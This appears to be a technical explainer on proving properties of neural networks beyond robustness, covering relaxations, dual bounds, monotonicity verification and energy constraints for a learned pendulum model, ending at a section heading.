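# Verifying neural network properties beyond robustness to small input changes

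## What it means to prove a property of a neural network

Neural network verification studies how to prove statements about the outputs of a trained neural network. A network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of learned weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on a test set of examples kept out of training. A network can have excellent accuracy on that set and still give a terrible output for an input almost identical to one it handles well. A common example comes from *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues. A classifier recognizes a photograph of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 0.0078 makes it label the picture a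 race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

Most proofs in the field show that no small change to one particular input changes the predicted label, a property that researchers call robustness. This is a fairly limited requirement. A learned model of a swinging pendulum, for example, should also not predict that the pendulum gains energy from nothing. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019), by Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car's vision system, for which mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable but mistaking a tree for another car is not.

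Verification research centers on robustness because it can be stated formally without defining what the network should recognize. Nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and anybody who could would probably not need the network, as Bollig observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). Robustness only requires the label to stay the same when the input changes slightly. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) gives much the same explanation for the field's continued focus on it. To prove anything richer, somebody first has to find a property that matters and can be written as a formula.

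### The DeepMind group

Much of the early work on properties beyond robustness to small input changes came from DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. Its members in 2019 were Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. This work began with *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), by Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues. The group set out its aims in a blog post in March 2019.

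The post takes its main idea from software engineering, where a bug is any behavior inconsistent with the specification of what the system is supposed to do. A network can have such bugs and still score well on its test set. Kohli and colleagues therefore wanted to search for inputs that break a specification, train networks to satisfy it, and prove that the networks do. They admitted that existing proof methods did not scale easily to modern networks. They also hoped for public tools, specifications closer to real-world concerns than small changes to images, and systems that could learn specifications from human feedback.

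The group did release a tool, *jax_verify*, an open-source library for JAX, a framework for numerical computing. It offers about ten verification methods through one interface. The user supplies a network and bounds on its inputs, and the library returns bounds on its outputs. Development has probably stopped, since the newest method on the library's list dates from 2021 and a mirror of the repository carries a notice that the owner archived it on October 21, 2024. The wider field remains active, and its annual competition, which began in 2020, held its seventh edition in Lisbon in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

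### Specifications and violations

Write f for the network and x for its input. An input set S is the set of inputs over which a statement must hold. In the definition that Qin and colleagues use, a specification is a function F of the input and the output, together with the demand that

F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in S.

A positive value of F means that the network violates the specification at that input. For example, the requirement that an output never exceed 1.5 can be written as F = f(x) − 1.5. Verification then becomes the optimization problem of maximizing F(x, f(x)) over all x in S. The specification holds if the maximum is zero or less; otherwise, the x that attains it is a counterexample.

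A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how this goes. Let x range over [−1, 1] and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common choice for the nonlinear function in a layer. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At least one of the two terms is therefore always zero, so y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. This makes the claim y ≤ 1.5 true. Nobody can read the answer off like this in a network with thousands of neurons, so the question is how a general method would check the claim.

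The method that requires the least computation is falsification, the search for an input that breaks the specification. The search starts at some point in S, computes the direction in which F rises fastest, takes a step that way, moves back to the nearest point of S if the step has left it, and repeats. Finding a single input in S with F above zero proves that the specification is false.

Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that a property holds. If the example network instead computes y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), then y reaches 2 at x = −1 and the claim y ≤ 1.5 is false. A search that starts at x = 0.3 and follows increasing y stops at x = 1, the edge of the input range, where y is only 1, so it finds no violation. It would have found one if it had started at a negative x. Choosing a better starting point is easy with one input but hard with thousands of pixels. Kohli and colleagues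 note that many image classifiers that looked robust under weak searches had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones.

Falsification gives a lower bound on the largest violation, but a proof needs an upper bound. If a method can show that F has an upper bound of zero or less over all of S, then no violation exists in S. A verifier that works this way is sound, meaning that whenever it reports that a property holds, the property holds, but it need not be complete. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues, defines a complete verifier as one that also never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't there. The DeepMind verifiers are sound but incomplete. When their upper bound is positive, the specification may be false, or the bound may just be loose.

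### Why not compute the exact answer?

If we knew whether each ReLU's input was positive or negative, the network would reduce to a linear function. Maximizing a linear function under linear constraints is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But if k of these inputs can take either sign as x varies over S, there are up to 2^k combinations of signs to check, or up to about a billion for k = 30.

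Clever algorithms usually skip most of the cases, but no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. The standard result is that checking the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits to the 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of small logical conditions. It translates 3-SAT into a network, so a fast general verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and identified the number of ReLU neurons as the source of the difficulty.

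Restricting the network does little to make verification easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and a single output. Dvijotham and colleagues also prove hardness for one hidden layer of sigmoids, the smooth S-shaped functions used in older networks. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), the low-precision arithmetic of deployed networks doesn't make the problem easier either, even though it leaves only finitely many values to consider. These results all concern linear specifications, which are the easy kind.

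Worst-case theorems don't establish how hard a typical network is to verify, so practical results matter too. In 2019 Qin and colleagues put the limit at a few thousand parameters for complete verifiers and several hundred thousand for incomplete ones. Both kinds have improved a lot since, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes anything beyond a few million neurons as a challenge. Researchers could reach larger networks only by giving up completeness, and how often an incomplete verifier fails to prove a true property depends on how loose its bounds are.

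### Two ways to bound the same network

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get an upper bound. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the upper bound combines the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights. For a ReLU, the method applies the ReLU to both bounds.

In the first version of the example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The input x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x. After the ReLUs, both values lie in [0, 1], so their sum lies in [0, 2]. The method therefore proves only that y ≤ 2. These bounds allow the violation F = y − 1.5 to be as large as 0.5, so the method cannot prove the claim, even though it is true.

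The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. Intervals cannot rule this out because they hold a separate range for each neuron and no information about how neurons vary together. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, cite an earlier proof that no ReLU network that computes |x| has interval bounds that are always exact, so building the absolute value from ReLUs in a different way would not fix the problem.

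Interval bound propagation takes very little computation, though. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, showed that a network can adapt during training until its interval bounds become tight, which is the starting point for verified training. Interval bounds tend to be loose for networks trained without that aim.

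The triangle relaxation keeps some of the missing information. Take a ReLU with input v, where v can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, and let a be its output. The exact relation between v and a is a line with a kink at zero. The relaxation replaces it with three inequalities:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ v
- a ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

The last one is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together the three enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the kinked line. The idea goes back to Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). It is a convex relaxation, which replaces an exact nonlinear constraint with a larger convex set that contains it. The relaxed constraints allow every output the real network can produce, so the relaxed maximum is never below the true maximum and the method is sound.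 All the constraints are linear, so for a linear specification the calculation is one linear program.

Both neurons in the example have l = −1 and u = 1. The upper inequality gives (x + 1)/2 for the first and (1 − x)/2 for the second. Add them, and x cancels:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

That is the true maximum. F is at most −0.5, which proves the claim. Each neuron's bound is still loose. At x = 0, for example, the triangle allows both neurons to output 0.5, although both actually output 0. But because the bounds depend on x, the looseness in one offsets the looseness in the other.

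Interval and triangle relaxations do not give exact bounds in general. Consider the larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [0, 1]. The true maximum is 1, but intervals give an upper bound of 2. The triangle relaxation gives x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes max in a form that the triangle relaxation always analyzes exactly, even though max never decreases as its inputs increase, so evaluating one corner of a box is enough to find its largest value there. Relaxing several neurons jointly gives tighter bounds, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, found that these bounds still aren't always exact unless one adds specially designed neurons or splits the input set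 into pieces.

Splitting the problem is often the better remedy for loose bounds. In the absolute-value example, we can divide [−1, 1] at zero and compute plain interval bounds on each half. On [0, 1], the second ReLU receives only negative numbers or zero, so it outputs 0 and y ≤ 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on [−1, 0]. This proves y ≤ 1 on the whole range, which a single interval calculation could not do. Branch-and-bound verifiers apply this method systematically, splitting a problem and bounding the parts until they have proved every part or found a violation. With enough splits they can be complete, but the exponential running time then returns.

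### Standard robustness and two ways past it

Robustness fits this definition. A classifier outputs a raw score, or logit, for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. For a test image x₀ with true label i, the input set is a box around x₀ containing every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most δ, the perturbation radius. The specification is that no other label j scores higher than the true one, so F = yⱼ − yᵢ. With ten labels there are nine such statements, and a verifier can check them one at a time.

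Robustness is convenient to verify because interval methods start from a box of inputs, and a linear program can maximize each F, which is a linear function of the outputs. Going beyond robustness means giving up either the box or the linearity of F, and these are separate changes.

One can keep the box of inputs and verify a nonlinear property of the output. Qin and colleagues did this with the energy of a pendulum, which involves the square of a speed, and with the probabilities of a classifier, which are ratios of exponentials of the logits. A relaxation that is exact for linear properties can be useless for these. In the absolute-value example, y² equals x² for every input, so the claim y² ≤ x² + 0.5 is true. But the triangle relaxation admits the point x = 0, y = 1, where the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5. The relaxation's upper bound of 1 on y is exact, but it doesn't help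 because the new claim relates the output to the input at each point. Qin and colleagues therefore relax the specification as well as the network. Their method requires an efficient way to construct a convex set containing every possible combination of input, output and value of F. Whether that set is tight enough has to be checked separately for each property.

One can sometimes verify a more complex property by combining linear specifications. Dvijotham and colleagues trained networks to predict, day by day, whether a software project on GitHub would pass 40 commits within 250 days. They wanted to bound how many times the prediction could flip if an attacker altered the input features by up to 3% at each step. They first used the verifier to find which labels the attacker could reach on each day, which takes only linear specifications. Then they used dynamic programming, a standard method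 for optimizing over sequences, to find the sequence of reachable labels with the most flips.

The other departure changes the input set and leaves the output property linear. The 2018 method allows any bounded set over which one can efficiently maximize a linear function. This is enough because the method bounds the worst violation through Lagrangian duality, which uses the input set only when maximizing a linear function of x. Suppose an attacker may change at most k pixels, each by at most δ. A linear function with weights w can then rise by at most δ times the sum of the k largest |wᵢ|, which can be computed mostly by sorting. The method can therefore handle this set even though it isn't convex. Dvijotham and colleagues also list monotonicity, where the input set contains every input at least as large as a given one in each coordinate.

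Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Fairness, for example, requires that two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision. The definition above can accommodate these relational specifications, although *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats them as a separate class. The pair of applicants becomes a single input, the pair of decisions becomes a single output, and the input set contains only pairs that agree on everything except gender. The verifier must then bound two copies of the network over all such pairs, instead of one copy over inputs near a single applicant.

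Much of the experimental work described as "beyond robustness" changes only the output property. All three experiments of Qin and colleagues still restrict inputs to boxes around test examples. They explain that a specification would ideally cover every reasonable input, but nobody knows how to define the reasonable images of a handwritten digit. Points near a real example are at least probably reasonable. This reasoning is hard to dispute for digits, but the restriction is a greater limitation for the pendulum. The law that energy must not grow applies in every state, and the state has only three coordinates, yet the proofs cover only small boxes around the states in the test data.

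The choice also affects what the reported numbers mean. Qin and colleagues report a verification bound, the share of test examples for which the verifier finds a proof over the surrounding box, and an adversarial bound, the share for which falsification finds no violation. The share for which the property actually holds lies between them. If the bounds are 90% and 95%, the verifier has failed to prove a true property for at most 5% of the examples, and a small gap is good evidence that the relaxation is tight. But each proof guarantees the property only inside its own box, and the 90% describes only the test set. Using it to predict results on new inputs assumes that they come from the same source as the test set, as ordinary test accuracy also does.

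## Monotonicity: proving that an output only rises with an input

A function is monotone in an input if raising that input, with all others fixed, never lowers the output. This is a natural requirement for models that make decisions about people. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) worked with about half a million loan records. They required that the predicted chance of default never fall as an applicant's debt grows relative to income, and never rise as the applicant's credit score or income increases. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) wanted a medical model's predicted risk of heart disease not to fall when blood pressure or cholesterol rises. Flipping the sign of an input turns a never-rising output into a never-falling one, so it is enough to consider the never-falling case.

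Ordinary training does not produce monotone networks. When Sivaraman and colleagues trained the best network they could find to predict cars' fuel economy, up to half of the data points had a counterexample to monotonicity. On their other datasets, the share reached 98%.

Violations are also easy to miss. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida, to predict whether a person would commit another crime within two years. The predicted risk should rise with each of four counts of past offenses. When they started from one person's record and varied each count separately, the risk rose every time. But when they changed several counts together, they found that a record with lower counts, and everything else the same, got a higher risk score.

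### Checking one applicant at a time

To state monotonicity as a verification problem, Dvijotham and colleagues fix a nominal input x₀ and compare it with every x that is at least as large in each coordinate. The specification is

F = f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ 0.

Running the network once gives the constant f(x₀), so F is linear in the output. In practice, features have maximum values, so the input set is a box from x₀ up to those maximums. The problem therefore has the same form as robustness, but the box is larger and not centered on x₀.

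This check only compares other inputs with x₀. Suppose a network gives an applicant a score of 0.2 at an income of $20,000, 0.6 at $40,000 and 0.4 at $60,000. The check at $20,000 succeeds because both higher incomes score better, but the score falls when income rises from $40,000 to $60,000. Monotonicity must hold for every pair of inputs in which one is at least as large as the other. Dvijotham and colleagues note that the network is monotone if the check succeeds for every x₀, but there are infinitely many possible values of x₀. Running the check on a test set gives a guarantee only for the applicants in that set.

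### A valid bound from any multipliers

Dvijotham and colleagues bound the largest violation with a Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique that replaces a constraint with a term in the objective that penalizes breaking it. The penalty weights are called multipliers, or dual variables.

A layer of the network imposes two equations. The weighted sums are z = Wx + b, where x holds the layer's inputs, and the activations are x′ = h(z), where h is the nonlinear function. The relaxation lets every x and z vary freely between known lower and upper bounds, which interval bound propagation can supply. It then adds two terms per layer to the objective:

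μ·(z − Wx − b) + λ·(x′ − h(z)).

In any real run of the network, both brackets are zero, so the new objective equals the old one. The new problem still allows every real run, along with many impossible ones, so its maximum cannot be lower than the true maximum. Because the brackets are zero in real runs whatever the values of μ and λ, any multipliers, positive or negative, give a valid upper bound.

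The relaxed problem is also easy to solve. The equations were the only thing that tied one layer to the next, and without them the objective is a sum of terms that each involve a single variable or the network's input. Each term has its own maximum:

- An activation x appears only in a linear term, so its best value is one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient.
- A weighted sum z appears in μz − λh(z). For a ReLU, it is enough to try both ends of the range and zero. Sigmoids have a formula.
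- The network's input appears in a linear function, which one maximizes over the input set.

Adding up these maxima gives the bound.

Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) again, with x in [−1, 1]. Its weighted sums are z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. With one hidden layer only the μ multipliers matter, and the relaxed objective is

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + μ₁(z₁ − x) + μ₂(z₂ + x),

where x, z₁ and z₂ can each be anything in [−1, 1]. Collecting the terms for each variable gives

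[ReLU(z₁) + μ₁z₁] + [ReLU(z₂) + μ₂z₂] + (μ₂ − μ₁)x.

If both multipliers are zero, each bracket reaches 1 and the last term vanishes, so the bound is 2, the same as from intervals. If both multipliers are −1/2, each bracket becomes ReLU(z) − z/2, which equals 1/2 at z = ±1 and 0 at z = 0. The last term vanishes again, so the bound is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the exact maximum.

Less careful choices of the multipliers still give correct bounds. Setting both to −0.3 gives a bound of 1.4, which is enough to prove the earlier claim that y ≤ 1.5. Setting both to 1 gives 4, which is too loose to prove it.

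Finding good multipliers is an unconstrained convex problem, and Dvijotham and colleagues solve it with a subgradient method, which is similar to gradient descent. They can stop at any time and keep the best bound found so far. The multipliers also serve as a certificate, because anyone who has them can recompute the bound without repeating the search.

Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the best multipliers give exactly the same bound as the earlier linear program built from triangle relaxations. Their method is more general, though, because the same derivation covers sigmoids and other activation functions, as well as input sets that are not boxes.

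Monotonicity is a hard test for any such relaxation, because it leaves no room for error. The input set contains x₀ itself, where F is exactly zero, so the largest violation is never below zero. A proof needs an upper bound of exactly zero. With robustness, a confident classifier leaves a margin that can absorb some looseness. Consider the network

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2)

on [−1, 1]. It is zero up to x = 0, then rises with slope 2, then with slope 1, so it is monotone. For x₀ = −1, the check asks whether g(x) ≥ 0. But at x = 0 the triangle relaxation lets the second ReLU output 0.25 when it really outputs 0, so the lower bound on g is −0.25 and the proof fails. The best multipliers fail by the same amount. Splitting the range at x = 1/2 fixes this, since the second ReLU is then linear on each part.

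### The GitHub experiment

Dvijotham and colleagues do not test monotonicity. Their closest experiment measures how often an attacker can make the GitHub classifier switch its prediction by changing the features by up to 3%. They trained the classifier on data from 10,000 repositories. Its inputs include the number of days left and the progress toward 40 commits, both scaled between 0 and 1.

Suppose that over five days the verifier cannot rule out either answer on days 1, 2 and 4, but proves that only "yes" is reachable on days 3 and 5. The sequence yes, no, yes, no, yes has four switches, the most possible. If the verifier can prove that day 4 is also always "yes", the maximum drops to two. A loose relaxation can only add reachable answers, so the computed maximum is always a valid upper bound on the true one. The best attack found gives a lower bound.

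They report both as curves, averaged over 100 repositories the network had not seen. The predictions are easy to attack in the early days, when little information is available.

A monotone classifier would have made this much easier. More days left and more progress should both make success more likely. If the network's score never fell when either input rose, it would be lowest at one corner of the attacker's box and highest at the opposite corner. Running the network at those two corners would then be enough to determine exactly which answers are reachable.

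### Two copies of the network

Monotonicity can be verified for every pair of inputs by treating it as a relational specification, like the fairness example, and bounding two copies of the network. The input set contains all pairs with x ≤ x′, and the specification is f(x) − f(x′) ≤ 0. This needs no new kind of verifier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the annual competition defines each problem as a single network with conditions on its inputs and outputs. Monotonicity fits this format if the two copies are combined into a larger network that takes x and an increase d ≥ 0 and outputs f(x) − f(x + d).

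Using two copies of the network doubles the number of neurons, and the relaxation can be very loose, even for a single ReLU, which is monotone. If two copies of the ReLU have inputs x ≤ x′, both in [−1, 1], and each is relaxed with a triangle, then at x = x′ = 0 the relaxation allows the first copy to output 0.5 and the second to output 0, a monotonicity violation of 0.5 between identical inputs.

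The remedy is to track the differences between the copies directly. If the input of a ReLU rises by some amount between 0 and 2, its output never falls and rises by at most that amount. This proves in one step that the ReLU is monotone. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* builds on this idea with a tool named SABRE, which adds a "relational neuron" for each pair of matching neurons to hold their difference. When the bounds are too loose, SABRE splits the problem according to whether one of these differences is positive or negative. It chooses which difference to split on using a Lagrangian dual like the one above, extended to both copies.

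The property in those tests is global robustness, which means that for any two inputs within a distance ε of each other, the outputs differ by at most δ. SABRE and the simpler method it runs first together settled 319 of 817 problems, on networks of roughly 300 to 9,500 neurons. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the simpler method settled 42 of 230 problems. Splitting on differences settled another 67 within a limit of seven minutes per problem, while splitting on individual neurons added at most 12. On one set of image networks, splitting on individual neurons settled up to 31 additional problems, compared with 23 for splitting on differences.

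These networks are small, and for the image networks, the "global" property covers only a small region. Both inputs must lie in a box around one image, where no pixel differs from the original by more than 12/256. The property still concerns pairs of inputs, but the region is much like those in ordinary robustness proofs. The SABRE experiments do not test monotonicity, which compares inputs that may be at opposite ends of a feature's range.

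### The sign of the derivative

Monotonicity can also be proved using only one copy of the network. A differentiable function is monotone in an input exactly when its derivative with respect to that input is never negative, so a verifier that proves this over the whole range of inputs has covered every pair. If the derivative stays well above zero, the proof also has a margin that comparisons of outputs lack.

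The derivative of a ReLU network is awkward to bound, though. Each ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. For the network g above, the derivative is 2s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. Treating the slopes separately allows s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1, which gives −1. This combination can't occur, because s₂ is 1 only when x is above 1/2, where s₁ is also 1. Relating both slopes to x with linear inequalities, but letting them take fractional values, improves the bound to −2/3, which is still negative and so doesn't prove monotonicity. Requiring the slopes to be 0 or 1 gives the exact minimum, 0, which proves that g never decreases.

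Liu and colleagues take this exact route. They write the smallest derivative as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a commercial solver. Their procedure alternates between training and verification:

1. Train the network with a penalty on negative derivatives, measured at 1,024 random inputs at each training step.
2. Ask the solver for the smallest derivative over the whole input range, or a lower bound on it.
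3. If the result is negative, multiply the weight of the penalty by 10 and train again.

They had to build a small margin into the penalty, because otherwise the smallest derivative always came out slightly below zero.

Verification took less than 4 seconds for a two-layer network with 100 neurons in its first layer, on a machine with 48 processor cores. But solving the problem exactly becomes impractical at around 1,000 binary variables. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues therefore split the network into pairs of layers and prove that each pair is monotone. This proves that the whole network is monotone, but some monotone networks fail the test, because two decreasing functions in a row also make an increasing one. To avoid this problem, they train every pair to be monotone, which restricts the networks they can find.

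Liu and colleagues' networks were slightly more accurate than deep lattice networks, an earlier design whose structure guarantees monotonicity. They reached 68.8% against 67.9% on COMPAS, 66.3% against 65.4% on chest X-rays, and 65.2% against 65.1% on the loan data, where the difference was negligible. But on the chest X-rays, Liu and colleagues also retrained the layers that process the image, which the lattice method could not do. With those layers frozen, their accuracy was 62.3%, the lowest in the comparison. Since all of these models are monotone, the comparison doesn't measure how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

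A convex relaxation can handle larger networks, but it may fail to prove monotonicity even when it holds. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) bound the derivative layer by layer. In a deep network, the derivative involves products of switches and the derivatives of later layers. Shi and colleagues enclose each product between two straight lines and prove that no other pair is tighter. Branch and bound can then tighten the bounds on the derivative.

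One experiment tested monotonicity on a network that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 test examples, one feature varied over its full range while the others stayed fixed. The method proved that the output rises with weekly working hours for 98% of the examples, with education for 58%, with age for 40% and with capital gains for 5%. An older method with looser interval bounds proved this for 95%, 55%, 32% and 0%, respectively.

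The 40% is hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues report no search for counterexamples. For the other 60% of people, the output may actually fall somewhere as age rises, or the relaxation may be too loose to prove that it doesn't. Nobody trained this network to be monotone, so many real violations would not be surprising. The proofs also change only one feature at a time, starting from one person's data, and this kind of check missed the violation on COMPAS.

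### Repairing the prediction

Sivaraman and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct each prediction as it is requested, instead of proving that the network is monotone. Given an input x, a solver searches all inputs that are no larger than x in the monotone features and identical in the rest. If any of them has a higher output than x, the system returns the highest such output instead.

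The corrected function, called the upper envelope, is always monotone because raising x only adds inputs to the search, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. A matching lower envelope takes the minimum over larger inputs. In the income example above, the upper envelope would raise the score at $60,000 from 0.4 to 0.6.

Checking one applicant proves nothing about the next, but the system repeats the search for each new applicant, so relying on a single nominal point is no longer a weakness. The search is also much easier than looking for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. On the fuel economy data, the correction took a few seconds per prediction, while finding the worst pair for one feature took 48.29 minutes.

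The correction hardly reduces accuracy. The mean squared error in predicting fuel economy fell from 9.33 to 9.19 with weight as the monotone feature, and rose to 9.63 with engine displacement. Accuracy in predicting heart disease stayed at 85%. On the census data that Shi and colleagues used, accuracy stayed at 84% after Sivaraman and colleagues enforced monotonicity in capital gains, the feature for which Shi and colleagues could prove little.

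Sivaraman and colleagues can also add the counterexamples to the training data. This reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by 62% on average and often improved accuracy. On Boston house prices, with crime rate as the monotone feature, the error fell from 14.37 to 11.66, and to 11.07 when the envelope was also used. Retraining alone doesn't guarantee monotonicity, so the deployed system still needs the solver. The solver takes a few seconds per answer, and longer for larger networks. That is acceptable for a loan decision but too slow for a controller that must react many times a second.

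### Networks that are monotone by construction

Building monotonicity into a network's architecture guarantees it with the least computation, since no verifier has to run. If every weight is zero or positive and every activation function is increasing, then every layer is increasing, and so is the whole network. This holds for all inputs, including ones far from the training data.

However, requiring non-negative weights can exclude useful functions. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and non-negative weights preserve convexity. A ReLU network with these weights can't represent min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off, so it can't learn that extra income stops mattering above some point. Older designs used sigmoids to avoid this, but sigmoids are harder to train and bound the output.

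Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, solve this problem by making the weights negative or zero. For example, the function min(x, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where both weights are −1. The two sign changes cancel, so the function still rises, but the upside-down ReLU flattens the top of the curve. They prove that with at least four layers, ReLU networks of this kind can approximate any monotone function. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. To make training easier, they also give a version in which the weights can have any sign and the activation function adjusts to it.

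How much accuracy a monotone architecture loses depends heavily on its design and the data. In the comparison by Sivaraman and colleagues, deep lattice networks had an error of 16.77 on fuel economy with weight as the monotone feature, compared with 9.33 for an unconstrained network. On the census data, they matched the unconstrained network.

Monotone parts can also help to verify networks that are not monotone. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) builds a network as the difference of two monotone ones, f = p − q. Over a box with lowest corner l and highest corner u, the output must lie between p(l) − q(u) and p(u) − q(l). Computing these bounds requires evaluating both parts at both corners, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

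These bounds depend on how one splits the function. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which ranges from 0 to 1. Writing it as x − 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 and 2. Writing it as min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −1 and 1. No split into monotone parts gives a narrower interval, because the width can't be less than the total amount the function rises and falls, which is 2 here. A function that oscillates a lot will therefore always get loose bounds from this method.

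Fingerhut and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the interval narrow, and its width came within 0.5% of the theoretical minimum. The intervals were 5.1% wider than those of α-CROWN, a much slower method that optimizes its linear relaxations and is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition. The architecture itself slightly reduced accuracy. On a pendulum model with three layers, the share of variance explained by the network fell from 99.4% to 98.8%, and on a model of water tanks it barely changed. These are small regression problems, so it is too early to say whether the approach would work for image classifiers.

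Monotone networks can also be used to prove that another system is safe. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) train a monotone neural network to show that a system such as a road network never enters an unsafe state. The neural network serves as a barrier certificate, a function whose value is below a threshold on the starting states, above it on the unsafe states, and unable to cross it as the system evolves. They assume that the system is monotone, so that more traffic now never means less traffic later, and that any state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. Under these assumptions, they prove that the system is safe if and only if a monotone certificate exists.

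This makes the certificate far easier to check. Both the system and the certificate are monotone, so within a box of states the certificate's value after one step is highest at the top corner, and one simulator query at that corner covers the whole box. Under mild conditions on how one divides up the states, the number of queries grows linearly with the number of state variables, whereas dense sampling would need exponentially many. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. The guarantee holds only if the system is monotone, which they take from prior knowledge of its physics or structure and do not prove from the simulator's output.

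## Energy in a learned pendulum: proving consistency with a physical law

A pendulum with friction loses energy as it swings and eventually hangs still. Engineers train networks to imitate such mechanical systems for simulation and control, but a network can simulate motion that gains energy from nothing. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) warn in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* that a controller trained in such a simulation may learn to exploit the extra energy instead of learning behavior that works on the real machine.

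Qin and colleagues describe a pendulum by its horizontal position w, its height h and its angular velocity ω. If it has mass m and length l, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, its energy is

E(w, h, ω) = mgh + ½ml²ω².

The network takes the current state and predicts the state a tenth of a second later, (w′, h′, ω′). The specification requires that the predicted state have no more energy than the current one:

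F = mg(h′ − h) + ½ml²(ω′² − ω²) ≤ 0.

Qin and colleagues call this conservation of energy, but the requirement only rules out increases in energy. A useless network that always predicts a pendulum hanging still at the bottom would satisfy it for every real state, so the property is meaningful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

As with monotonicity, even a small error can break the energy law. A slow pendulum loses very little energy in a tenth of a second, and one at rest at the bottom has none to lose. If the network predicts the right position for the resting pendulum but gives it even a slight speed, it breaks the law.

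### A convex set around the specification

Because F contains squares, Qin and colleagues have to relax it as well as the network. Let S be the box of inputs and R a box that contains every output the network can produce on S. Interval bound propagation can compute R. The specification is convex-relaxable if an efficient procedure can construct a closed and bounded convex set C that contains every triple (x, y, z) with x in S, y in R and z = F(x, y).

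The verifier then maximizes z under three conditions:

- (x, y, z) lies in C
- the relaxed layers of the network allow output y for input x
- every neuron stays within its bounds

This is a convex problem, so a solver can find its maximum efficiently. If the maximum is zero or negative, the specification holds. If some input x* in S violated it, then x*, the network's actual output f(x*) and the positive value F(x*, f(x*)) would satisfy all three conditions, so the maximum would be positive.

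The definition is easy to satisfy. Given a lower and an upper bound on F over the two boxes, the box of all triples whose z lies between those bounds is a valid C. But this C ignores how z depends on x and y, so it gives the same crude bound whatever the network does. The hard part is finding a tighter C. Qin and colleagues construct one for quadratic functions, which covers the pendulum, and another for functions of softmax probabilities.

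### Relaxing squares and products

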